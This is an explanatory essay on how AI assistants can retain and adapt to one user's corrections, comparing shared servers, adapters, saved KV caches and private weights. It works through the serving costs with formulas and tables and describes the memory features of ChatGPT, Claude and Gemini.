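# Shared servers and personal local models: what each lets an AI system remember and adapt

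## What a deployed model keeps, and where it runs

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Most people use one through a chat service or an app that sends their text to a company's servers, where one model answers thousands of customers at once. This is shared serving, which engineers also call multi-tenant serving. Other people run a smaller model on a laptop or rent a machine that only they use. The choice affects how much a model can retain about one person, how closely its behaviour can adapt to them, and who can check that behaviour or undo a change to it.

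A hypothetical lawyer has twelve years of case notes, about 1.5 million words, and has used an AI assistant every working day for a year. She has corrected it about 400 times. Some corrections are facts, such as the date of a break clause in a client's lease. Some concern format, such as putting the day first in dates. Many have a condition, such as capping the client's indemnity at the contract fee unless the other side is a public body. The assistant's drafts follow a correction within the same conversation, but the next morning it produces an uncapped indemnity again. What would have to change, and on which machine, for the corrections to last?

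### Tokens, weights and the forward pass

Software first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English that 100 tokens make about 75 words. By that rule, the lawyer's notes come to about two million tokens, and her corrections, at thirty words each, come to about 16,000.

A deployed model consists almost entirely of weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how it turns input into output. DeepSeek V3 has about 700 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, according to the chip designer Reiner Pope in Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope*, a recorded blackboard lecture.

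In a forward pass, the chip turns the tokens into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the model's weights layer by layer, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, then the chip makes another pass for the next token. A 300-word letter takes roughly 400 passes. The chip reads the weights on each pass but doesn't change them. A shared server processes requests from many users together in a batch, which is efficient because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch.

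The text a model receives for one request is its context. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, counts nearly everything towards it: standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents, results from searches and other tools, and the answer itself. The context window is the maximum size of the context, which is a million tokens for most current Claude models and 200,000 for the others. The larger window could hold all of the lawyer's corrections sixty times over, but her notes are too long for it, so software has to choose which notes to give the model.

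A chat feels continuous because the app resends the whole conversation at every turn, but the server doesn't have to recompute all of it. As the model processes each token, every layer produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, then mixes in their values. The server stores these lists in the KV cache. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this "activation memory", in contrast to the "parametric memory" in the weights (also called parameters). The cache keeps earlier text available for a new question without changing the weights. This saves computation, but cached tokens still take up room in the context window.

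### Training and use

A model's weights start out as random numbers. During training, a program runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The developer then stops training and freezes the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A standard deployed model does not change its weights while it answers. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them either, as the AI news publication Transformer points out in *Teaching AI to learn*.

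Developers collect feedback and train new versions on it. But everyone gets the same new version, so it is unlikely to learn a rule about indemnities that one lawyer follows and another rejects.

There are exceptions in research. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that do adjust weights at the moment of use. In SEAL, a system built at MIT, a model rewrites new information as study notes and then trains on them. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains this for lay readers. Continual learning means changing a model's weights after release, based on data it encounters in use. Hou and colleagues also apply the term to changes in the notes, skills and rules that surround a model. The narrower sense is more useful to anyone deciding where to make a change, because notes are stored outside the model and weights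 are part of it.

### Remembering and adapting

A system remembers if it can recall something from an earlier session, and it adapts if its behaviour changes on new cases. The lawyer could test memory by asking the assistant what she told it about indemnities. She could test adaptation by giving it a contract for a client new to the assistant, without mentioning indemnities, and reading the draft.

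A system can know a user's preference and still fail to follow it. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated users with stable preferences about how an assistant should treat them, such as how much it explains and when it acts without asking. In one condition, they wrote the correct preference into the prompt so that the model did not have to recall it. One model was told that its user did not want to see its reasoning. It correctly selected the setting "Hide", but its reply then included a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

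*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) presents a benchmark built around much the same distinction. In each of its 71 scenarios, someone corrects an assistant's work on one company, and the test question concerns a different company. With no memory, the assistant complied with 10% of what the corrections required. Two memory products designed mainly to store facts, Mem0 and Zep, raised that to 12% and 15%. The researchers' own system, which rewrites corrections as short commands and inserts each one at the step of the work where it applies, reached 95%. The same team designed the benchmark and the winning system, and it concedes that the two products might do better with other settings, so there is some reason to doubt the size of the gap. Every system used the same model with the same frozen weights, so adaptation does not require changing the weights, and inserting a sentence at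 the right step can be enough.

A correction can go astray at several points between the store and the draft. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, separates the material a system could draw on from the context a model actually receives, and names four failures. Applied to the indemnity rule, they look like this:

- Availability: nobody saved the rule, or it sits in a file the assistant cannot open.
- Fidelity: a summary kept "cap indemnities" and dropped the exception for public bodies.
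- Selection: the rule is in the store, but a search prompted by the new contract does not fetch it.
- Utilization: the rule is in the context and the draft ignores it.

The unwanted "Why that day:" section was a utilization failure. Li and colleagues also traced a selection failure. A user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant, and three search-based memory systems had all stored the objection. None retrieved it the next time the matter came up, and the assistant again chose a high level of unprompted contact. Preventing this would have required better search rather than better storage.

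### Four places for one user's state

Per-user state is everything stored for one user that changes what the model does for that user. It can be stored in four places. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) mainly distinguish memory outside the model, in text and databases, from memory inside its computation, in caches, adapters and weights. They judge external memory easier to inspect, correct and delete.

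Stored text is the simplest kind of memory. It includes notes, rules, project files and old transcripts, and software copies some of it into the context when a request comes in. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the example of a user who states a preference on a Tuesday. Claude writes a note, and on Thursday the app adds the note to a new conversation before the user's first message. If the lawyer's corrections are stored in such a file, she can open it, read it, and delete a rule she no longer agrees with.

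A saved KV cache contains the keys and values the model computed when it processed the text. The server keeps them after the conversation ends and loads them later, so the model doesn't have to process the same pages twice. The lawyer could not read this file, so she would want to keep the original text as well. A different model could not use the file either, because the numbers only make sense together with the weights that produced them.

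An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model, the trained model that many users or adapters share. The usual form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is trained on examples. Transformer compares it to a sticky note with your own modifications in a cookbook. Adapters can carry information as well as habits. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) describes methods that put the contents of documents into an adapter so that the text need not go into the prompt. The lawyer's 400 corrections would become training examples. The tendency to cap indemnities would then be stored in the adapter's weights, with no line in any file that states it, and removing that one rule would probably require retraining the adapter.

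The last possibility is a full private copy of the weights, in which training may change any of them. This allows the most extensive changes, and the lawyer's model would share no weights with anyone else's.

These categories overlap somewhat. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) sorts eight methods by what each one carries forward from one stage of learning to the next. Some carry an evolved prompt or a playbook in plain text, and others carry the full set of weights. One method, Cartridges, leaves the base model frozen and trains a small component that stands in for a long context, so it falls between a saved cache and an adapter. A system can also store information in several places at once, such as an adapter for the lawyer's drafting style and a text file for the facts of each case.

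### Four places to run the model

The state has to meet a model on some machine, and the machines differ in who controls them.

| Where the model runs | Who controls the machine | Whose requests it handles | Who could read the lawyer's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared server | The provider | Those of many customers, in common batches | The provider |
| Reserved server | The provider or a cloud company | Those of one customer | The company that runs the machine |
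| Attested server | An outside operator | Those of one customer or many | By design, not the operator |
| The user's own machine | The lawyer | Her own | Whoever can unlock the machine |

An attested server is a remote machine that can prove cryptographically which software it runs and is designed to keep its operator from reading the data. A local model runs on hardware that its user controls, so the term covers only the bottom row.

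"Open model" and "local model" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An open model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify, whether on their own hardware or on a remote server. Li and colleagues tested models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, both known for open weights, through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to remote servers. Open models can also run locally. In a passage of his lecture page that advertises Google's open model Gemma 4, Patel describes running it on a laptop with the internet switched off. Conversely, a phone maker can ship a model inside its operating system without publishing the weights. That model runs on the owner's hardware, but the owner may be unable to alter it.

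The lawyer's choice of what the model keeps therefore limits where she can run it. Text works with any model on any machine. A saved cache requires control of the server or a provider that offers caching as a service. An adapter requires either the weights or a provider willing to train and host one. According to Transformer, Google does this on its Vertex AI platform, where customers can adapt Gemini models with LoRA. She can keep and change a full private copy only if the weights are open or the developer agrees to hand them over.

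## Working out what private state costs on a shared server

A provider that hosts a private copy of the weights for the lawyer has to charge her for it, and the price depends on how much of the work the provider can share among its customers. A rough estimate only requires comparing the time a server's chips need to do the arithmetic with the time they need to fetch the numbers from memory.

The example throughout is a dense model, meaning one that uses every weight for every token. Its 70 billion weights take 8 bits each, so they fill 70 GB. It has 80 layers, and for each token every layer stores eight keys and eight values, each a list of 128 numbers (in engineers' terms, 8 key-value heads of size 128). The model runs on a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Together the chips have 640 GB of memory, read from it at 26.8 terabytes a second, and do about 16 quadrillion 8-bit operations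 a second. The H100 is several years old, but most of the results below depend on the ratio of calculating speed to reading speed, which has stayed fairly stable across chip generations, as Reiner Pope points out in the April 2026 lecture recorded by Dwarkesh.

### The time for one step

In each step, a server generates one token for every request in the batch, and its chips have two jobs. They do the arithmetic, which comes to two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per weight for each new token. They also read from memory, fetching the weights and the KV cache of every user in the batch. The two jobs overlap, so the step lasts as long as the slower one:

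`step time = max( 2Nb / C , (pN + bK) / B )`

- N is the number of weights, and p is the number of bytes each one takes.
- b is the batch size, the number of requests in the step.
- K is the size in bytes of one user's KV cache.
- C is the number of operations the chips can do in a second.
- B is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chips can read in a second.

The whole batch shares one reading of the weights, so pN appears once. The caches appear b times, because each one holds a different user's text. Dividing by the batch size gives the cost of one token:

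`server time per token = max( 2N / C , pN / (bB) + K / B )`

Only the term for reading the weights shrinks as the batch grows. Each user pays the full price of reading their own cache.

In the example, reading the weights takes 2.6 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.009. A server with a single user spends about a third of one percent of the step calculating and the rest waiting for memory. A second user with a short conversation adds almost no time to the step, so the cost per token halves.

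### How large a batch has to be

Larger batches save money until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the break-even point for a dense model with contexts so short that the caches hardly matter:

`b* = pC / (2B)`

For the example server this comes to about 295 requests. Beyond that number, adding requests makes each step take longer without lowering the cost per token, so a provider does better to send the extra requests to a second copy of the model. The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights, so a small dense model needs as large a batch as a big one. A user alone on the server pays about 295 times as much per token as a user in a full batch.

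The formula also ignores the network. Eight chips that share one model have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, which by Erdil's approximation adds about 1.2 milliseconds to each step in the example. That hardly matters in a long step with many users, but it lengthens a lone user's step from 2.6 milliseconds to 3.8. It also limits how much speed a private customer can buy. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model of the same size as the example, reaches a maximum of 234 tokens a second on 26 chips and would slow down if more were added.

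Most of the largest models are no longer dense. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This reduces the arithmetic per token, but different tokens need different experts, so a large batch still makes the chips read nearly all the weights. The break-even batch is therefore larger than for a dense model. In the lecture for Dwarkesh, Pope puts it at about 300 times the ratio of total to active weights. Pope assumes a DeepSeek model uses one expert in eight, which gives 2,400 sequences (separate conversations, each waiting for its next token), and uses a working figure of 2,000 to 3,000. Real servers tend to run somewhat larger batches because chips don't reach their rated speeds.

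That working figure looks low for current open models. If we count weights instead of experts, DeepSeek V3 has about 19 for every one it uses on a token, which gives about 5,700 sequences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active, and the same rule gives nearly 10,000. The true number for that model is probably about half as large, because it stores its expert weights in 4 bits, which makes them quicker to read, but current chips still multiply them at 8-bit speed.

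By Pope's rule of thumb, a typical step takes about 20 milliseconds, because that is roughly how long a chip needs to read its whole memory once. The example server needs 24 milliseconds. A provider fills the memory with weights and caches and reads all of it in each step, so a longer step would only leave time to read the same numbers again, which has no benefit. At 2,000 sequences and about 64 steps a second, the server needs 128,000 tokens of work every second. Pope remembers Google announcing worldwide traffic for its Gemini models in the hundreds of millions of tokens a second, so one efficient installation needs about a thousandth of that.

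Pope also says that serving without batches can cost up to a thousand times as much. This is best read as an upper estimate, because Pope assumes that every step reads all the weights. Erdil accounts for the fact that a lone request uses only a few experts, so the chips can skip the rest. With that correction, the penalty for a mixture-of-experts model falls back to about 300 times. In practice it is higher, because providers usually place different experts on different chips, and a lone request leaves most of those chips idle.

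### Nine private copies or seventeen long conversations

Everything the chips read also has to fit in memory. The example server has room for nine full private copies of the weights, which take up 630 GB. The remaining 10 GB has to hold all nine users' KV caches, so each user gets about 3,400 tokens, or 2,500 words.

The size of a KV cache per token depends on the model's design. For each token, the example model stores a key and a value in each of 80 layers, for each of 8 heads. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision. The total is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 GB. One shared copy of the weights leaves 570 GB free, enough for 17 such caches.

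A long private context therefore also takes a lot of memory. The lawyer's 400 corrections, at about 16,000 tokens, would take 5.2 GB while she is using them. Her twelve years of notes would take 655 GB, more than the whole server has, even if they fit in the model's context window. At about 214,000 tokens, a user's cache takes as much memory as a private copy of the weights.

The next table compares the two arrangements at different context lengths. In both cases the server is nearly full and takes about 24 milliseconds to generate one more token for every user, so the difference in cost comes almost entirely from how many users fit.

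| Context per user | KV cache per user | Users sharing one copy | Users with private copies | Cost per token of a private copy, relative to sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.33 GB | 1,739 | 9 | about 190 times |
| 10,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | 173 | 8 | about 20 times |
| 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 17 | 6 | about 3 times |

Private weights are prohibitively expensive for short chats, as is usually claimed, but their cost relative to shared weights falls as contexts grow. When each user has a context of 100,000 tokens, the cache already costs so much that adding a private model only triples the cost per user.

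The table also shows that the break-even formula is of little use for long conversations. Past about 720 tokens of context, the example server takes longer to read a user's cache than to do the arithmetic for that user's next token. Adding users then adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so no batch is large enough to keep the chips fully busy. Pope leaves the cache out for simplicity and says that including it would raise the best batch size, but this model has no balance point when each user has a few pages of text.

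At the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumes, the server costs $16 an hour, or about $11,700 a month. One of the 173 places with a 10,000-token context then costs about $68 a month, and one of the eight private copies about $1,460. The shared version costs 61 cents per million tokens generated, roughly comparable to the 90 cents per million that Erdil reports one company charged for access to Llama 3 70B in 2024. These figures assume that every place is always busy. When the lawyer goes home, another customer can use her place in a shared batch, but her private weights are of no use to anyone else.

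The penalty is smaller for reading than for writing. When the lawyer submits a 10,000-token contract, the model can process all the tokens together, like a batch of 10,000 requests, so the chips get full use out of the weights even with one user. Pope recalls providers' output tokens costing three to five times as much as input tokens, and takes the gap as a sign that generation spends most of its time waiting for memory. If the example model reads a 10,000-token contract and writes a 400-token letter, the penalty for a private copy falls from about 20 times to about 8. A user who mostly wants short answers about long documents therefore loses less by having her own weights than someone who wants long drafts.

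### Keeping the batch full

Requests arrive at random and finish at different times. With continuous batching, software chooses the batch again at every step, so a finished request leaves at once and a waiting one takes its place. If the server instead waited for the whole batch to finish, a request for one sentence would hold its place until someone else's essay was done. Pope compares continuous batching to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request that just misses one train waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next, and its first step takes another 20, so the longest delay before that step is complete is about 40 milliseconds.

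Memory has a similar problem, because nobody knows in advance how long a conversation will get. Reserving space for 100,000 tokens would tie up 33 GB for a chat that might stop at 5,000. Paged cache memory avoids this by allocating fixed-size blocks as the conversation grows, so each conversation wastes at most part of its last block. *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (2026), a study of the computing load from models that direct robots, used a serving program called vLLM with blocks of 784 tokens. In the example model, each block would take about 257 MB, and the 5,000-token chat would need seven of them, or 1.8 GB. The 17 long caches and 173 shorter ones in the calculations above are realistic only with a system like this.

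### Smaller caches

The example's 0.33 MB per token belongs to a design that several developers have since improved on. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open model that needs 890 bytes per token for the part of its cache that grows with the text, about 370 times less than the example. Several savings multiply together:

- The attention heads in a layer share one compact entry per token instead of storing separate keys and values.
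- One entry can cover several neighbouring tokens.
- Some layers reuse the entries of an earlier layer and store none of their own.
- Each number takes about 4 bits instead of 16.

The model also keeps a detailed cache of the most recent tokens, but its size is fixed however long the conversation gets. At 890 bytes per token, 100,000 tokens take 89 MB, and the full window of a million tokens takes 0.89 GB.

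Caches have shrunk quickly. *DeepSeek-V4* had already cut the cache for a million tokens to a tenth of its predecessor's, and the cache in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* is about a quarter the size of the smaller V4 model's. To save time, each layer looks at only the few hundred older entries that seem most relevant to the current token, and DeepSeek warns that selection errors could hurt performance in situations it hasn't tested. A provider also can't simply apply the whole design to an existing model, because the model has to learn during training to work with shared and compressed entries.

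Smaller caches reduce the memory that private contexts need, which makes private weights look worse by comparison. If the example model needed only 890 bytes per token, thousands of users with 100,000-token contexts could share one copy before arithmetic rather than memory set the limit. The server could still hold only nine private copies, so the penalty for a private copy at that context length would rise from about 3 times to about 300 times. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself has 552 billion weights in its main network. Even at 4 bits each, they take 276 GB, enough memory for the caches of 310 users with a million tokens each. A provider with that choice has little reason to offer private weights unless the private part is small, such as an adapter, which can be a hundredth of the model's size or less.

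### One user who fills the batch

So far we have assumed that each user sends one request at a time. But the requests in a batch only have to use the same weights, so they can all come from one person.

This could happen with agents, models that carry out a task over many steps and use tools along the way. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans a task, creates other agents as needed, and has several of them work at the same time. If they all run on the user's private copy, their requests can share each read of its weights, just as strangers' requests do on a public service. Any change to those weights would also reach the whole swarm at once. However, the agents all have to use the same model, because requests to different models can't share a batch, and the *SwarmBench* definition allows the orchestrator to give different agents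 different models.

The next table shows how much work one user would need for the example model, assuming a private copy of the weights, 10,000 tokens of context per agent and $2 per chip-hour.

| Agents generating at once | H100 chips | Tokens generated per day | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 million | $12 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 million | $4.40 |
| 27 | 2 | 99 million | $1 |
| 173 | 8 | 630 million | $0.61 |

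The last row matches the cost of the shared service because it is the same server with a single customer. The third row is more encouraging for private weights. A user running 27 agents on two chips pays about 1.6 times the shared cost, even though 27 is far below the 295 simultaneous requests needed to break even under the formula. At this context length, most of the cost comes from the agents' caches, which would cost as much on a shared server. Agents also spend time waiting for searches and programs to finish, so the user would need rather more than 27 agents to keep 27 generating at all times.

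A large mixture-of-experts model needs much more traffic to run efficiently. Pope's figures of 2,000 sequences at once and 128,000 tokens a second work out to 11 billion tokens a day. A big company might have that much work for one private model, but one person probably would not.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares teams of agents with single agents on two sets of programming tasks. On the first, teams succeeded in 30% of attempts after eight hours, against 20% for single agents. On the second, teams scored 33% after twenty hours, against 28%. The results are preliminary and compare the strongest configurations of each kind. Teams and single agents were also given equal time rather than equal computing, so part of the gain may come from doing more work in that time. Still, a user with a deadline has a reason to run agents in parallel, which generates the traffic that makes private weights affordable.

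In *Guardian Angels* (2025), the writer Gwern Branwen proposes a personal model that learns to imitate one person's values and preferences and works for that person. Gwern argues that such a model should never be idle, because it can always find more to do, such as supervising other agents or working out better questions to ask its user. Its throughput could then come reasonably close to that of a shared service.

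Constant work removes the cost of idle hardware, but it doesn't fill a batch. The first row of the table already assumes that the chip runs all day and generates 4 million tokens, twice the length of the lawyer's twelve years of notes, yet each token still costs about 20 times as much as on the shared server. To fill a batch, Gwern's model would have to handle many tasks in parallel, and the essay describes it as overseeing a pyramid of agents. The figures for swarms apply if those agents use the personal model itself, but agents that run on ordinary shared models add nothing to its batch. Gwern also wants the weights to change during use, which the essay puts at more than three times the normal cost, before any loss from the difficulty of batching. Inventing tasks to fill spare capacity lowers the cost per token but not the bill, so it only helps if the extra work is useful.

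The argument in *Guardian Angels* doesn't depend on low cost, however. *Guardian Angels* suggests planning for more than $1,000 a month and giving each early customer a dedicated chip, which at $2 an hour would cost about $1,460 a month. Gwern mainly argues that a model with frozen weights may never perform as well for its user, which would make its lower price irrelevant. A busy lawyer might pay that much for an assistant that reliably remembers when to cap an indemnity, but she would be wasting her money if a page of stored text did the job equally well.

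## Storing a user's history as text and cached context

The lawyer's 400 corrections take up about 70 kilobytes as plain text. A provider can keep that file on an ordinary disk and copy the relevant lines into her context when she sends a request. A server can process her request in the same batch as other users' requests because they all use the same weights and differ only in their input. Any idle server can handle the request because the text arrives with it, and the file still works when the provider replaces the model. For these reasons, stored text is the default form of memory on shared servers.

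### From a conversation to a note and back

The software first has to decide what to record. The simplest trigger is an explicit request, such as "remember this". A model can also pick out facts during the conversation, or a background process can go through conversations later. Background processing catches things nobody thought to flag, but the provider has to pay for a model to read the conversations a second time.

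Next, a model writes the note. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on how much good notes can help a model with frozen weights, explains that this is hard because the model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself would not know, then express it in as few words as possible. The essay recommends keeping short notes in the context permanently and longer documentation on disk, where the model can look things up. For the lawyer, a short note could record that she has rules on indemnities and where to find them. A file on disk would hold the rules, including the exception for public bodies.

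An index makes the notes searchable. Usually a small model turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. When a request comes in, the software computes its embedding and fetches the notes with the closest numbers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It works well even when the wording differs, so a question about "hold harmless" clauses can retrieve a note about indemnities. But it can miss the lawyer's rules when the request is "tidy up this contract", which doesn't resemble any of them even if half apply.

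Newer systems therefore let the model run as many of its own searches as it needs. A reader's comment under *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes recursive language models, which go further by keeping the input in a programming environment, outside the context window. The model writes code to look through the input and calls itself on parts of it. According to the comment, this worked better than ordinary prompting, even on inputs that fit in the window. With GPT-5, the median cost was about the same, but each task took several times longer.

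The software then inserts the selected notes, either at the start of the conversation or just before the step they concern. A person or program also has to maintain the store, replacing a rule when the lawyer changes her mind and deleting what she wants forgotten. Copies make this harder, because the same fact may be in the original conversation, a note and a summary of several notes.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

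ChatGPT's memory relies heavily on background processing. From April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories, which it wrote during conversations, mostly when the user gave a strong cue. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through past chats and works out what to carry forward. The version it began releasing in 2026 also updates notes over time, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI cut the computing needed to offer this to free users to about a fifth of what it had been, which suggests that writing memories had taken considerable computing.

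Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit details that the system can still use. Those details can come from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT doesn't search the history for every reply, and the list of sources below an answer may be incomplete. Choosing "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the original material. To remove a fact fully, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where it came up, and any other copy in a file or connected app.

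Some people preferred the explicit list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user calls the change disruptive and says they had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer". This is only one complaint, but the lawyer might well share it, because her indemnity rule works more like a setting than a fact about her. Where OpenAI offers the option, users can switch back to the old list.

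Claude used to summarize the user's conversations every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude would instead save short topic files during the conversation. The user can open, edit or delete each file. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats with RAG, and the user can see these searches in the conversation.

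Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes several limits that would matter to the lawyer:

- Deleting a chat doesn't delete the notes that Claude made from it.
- A project's memory stays out of other projects, but Claude can use it in chats outside projects unless she changes a setting.
- Claude never saves certain information, including criminal history and immigration status, even if she asks.
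- Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, uses memory when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on her own computer.

Gemini can search a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube history and past chats, if the user allows it. Emails and photos alone often exceed Gemini 3's million-token context window by orders of magnitude (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*), so the model searches for what it needs. The system then condenses the results, which Google calls "context packing". According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini also assesses whether instructions, past chats or connected apps would help with a given question.

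In November 2026, Google began rolling out a Memory summary for Gemini, which sorts remembered details into categories such as work and relationships. Users can edit the details and see a history of changes. Google officially limits the feature to adult subscribers in the US, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also worked on a free account abroad. If a user wants to delete a fact that came from a connected app, Google tells them to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, because Gemini could still find the fact in whichever one remained.

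None of these features gives a user private weights. Depending on the user's settings and account type, the companies may use some conversations to train later shared models, and human reviewers may read some of them. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. That probably rules out the consumer version of Gemini for most of the lawyer's files.

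### Notes, long contexts and saved caches

A provider could avoid selecting notes by putting the user's whole history in the context, as long as it fits. It could also save the KV cache for that history and load it when the user returns. Both take much more computation or storage than retrieving a few notes.

The table below compares them for 100,000 tokens of history, using the 70-billion-weight model and eight-chip server from the previous cost calculations. It assumes that retrieval selects 2,000 tokens and that a disk reads 10 GB a second. The last column covers only the cost of using the history to write a 400-token letter, excluding the new contract, the search for notes and storage.

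| Form of memory | Stored between uses | Time to prepare | Server memory in use | Server cost per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved notes | 0.5 MB of text, plus an index | 0.02 seconds | 0.7 GB | 0.01 cents |
| Whole history as text | 0.5 MB of text | 1.7 seconds | 33 GB | 1 cent |
| Saved KV cache | 33 GB | 3.3 seconds from one disk | 33 GB | 0.25 cents |
| Trained compressed cache | 0.85 GB | 0.1 seconds from one disk | 0.85 GB | 0.01 cents, plus training |

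Using the whole history costs about 80 times as much as using the retrieved notes. The lawyer would hardly notice a cent per letter, but it would add up for a provider with hundreds of millions of users. A saved cache removes only the cost of processing the history at the start. The chips still read all 33 GB for every token of the letter.

The compressed cache in the last row is based on *Cartridges*, by Eyuboglu, Ehrlich, Arora and colleagues (2025), the method mentioned earlier that trains a small set of keys and values to stand in for a long text. The model first generates many practice conversations about the text. Training then adjusts the small cache until the model's predictions match those it makes with the full text in its context. On difficult tests with long documents, the compressed caches matched the accuracy of the full text, used 38.6 times less memory and allowed 26.4 times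 the peak throughput. The table assumes the example model could achieve the same memory saving.

Training a cache like this takes far more computation than processing the text once, so it suits material that many requests will use and that rarely changes. The lawyer's closed case files might qualify. Her corrections are a poor fit, because each new one would require more training.

### When to reload a cache

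Whether a saved cache loads faster than the server can recompute it depends on the length of the text and the speed of the storage:

`recompute time = ( 2NL + aL²/2 ) / C`

`reload time = kL / D`

- L is the number of tokens in the saved text.
- N and C are the number of weights and the chips' operations per second, as before.
- k is the size of the cache per token, 327,680 bytes in the example.
- D is the number of bytes per second that the storage can deliver.
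- a is the number of operations needed to compare a token with one earlier token and mix in its value. It comes to about 2.6 million if each layer makes 64 such comparisons in parallel, as in Llama 3 70B.

The L² term is there because each token has to be compared with every token before it. Reloading is faster when

`D > kC / ( 2N + aL/2 )`

For a short text, loading the cache is faster than recomputing it only if the storage delivers more than 37 GB a second. The threshold is 19 GB a second at 100,000 tokens and 3.6 at a million. A single disk at 10 GB a second is too slow at 100,000 tokens but easily fast enough at a million. The server's main memory can typically supply the eight chips at several hundred GB a second, so loading a cache from there is faster than recomputing it at any of these lengths.

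Besides speed, the provider has to consider the cost of storage. At an assumed 8 cents per GB per month, storing the 33 GB cache costs $2.62 a month. Recomputing it takes 1.7 seconds of server time and costs about 0.75 cents, so a month of storage costs as much as recomputing the cache about 350 times. Keeping the cache is cheaper than recomputing it only if the user comes back within about two hours, or four if the chips run at half their rated speed. A sensible provider would therefore keep the lawyer's cache during her workday and delete it afterward.

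With the compact cache design of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same history would take only 89 MB. Storing it for a month would cost about as much as recomputing it once on the example server, so saving the cache would be cheaper if the history is used again within a month, rather than within two hours. If other developers adopt similar designs, saved caches could become practical for long-term storage.

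A provider can reuse a saved cache only up to the first change in the text. In every layer after the first, a token's keys and values depend partly on earlier tokens, so editing a note near the beginning invalidates the cache for everything after it. The usual solution is to put stable material first and retrieved notes last. Permanently deleting a note also requires deleting any cache computed from it.

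### How often memory fails

OpenAI tested its three generations of memory on recalling facts, following preferences and taking account of the passage of time. One of its examples asks what a user needs to buy for their underwater photography setup, which the model can answer well only if it remembers which camera they own. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports the scores:

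| What the test measured | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | – | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

OpenAI designed both the system and the test, so these numbers are better evidence of its progress than of how ChatGPT compares with other products. Even so, the newest version failed more than a quarter of the preference questions, and most of the lawyer's corrections are preferences.

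*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an older public benchmark, helps show where such failures come from. It hid the evidence for 500 questions in long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant. Some questions required combining several sessions, and others concerned facts that had since changed. Models scored 30% to 60% lower when they had to find the evidence in about 115,000 tokens of history than when they received only the relevant sessions. Those models are now out of date, so the size of the drop probably is too, but the result shows that a model can use a history poorly even when it fits in the context window.

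Google publishes a list of Gemini's failures. When Gemini summarizes a user's activities from last month, it may cover only a fraction of them because its search didn't find the rest. It may also overlook a correction. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse. The lawyer's uncapped indemnity is the same kind of failure, but its consequences could be more serious.

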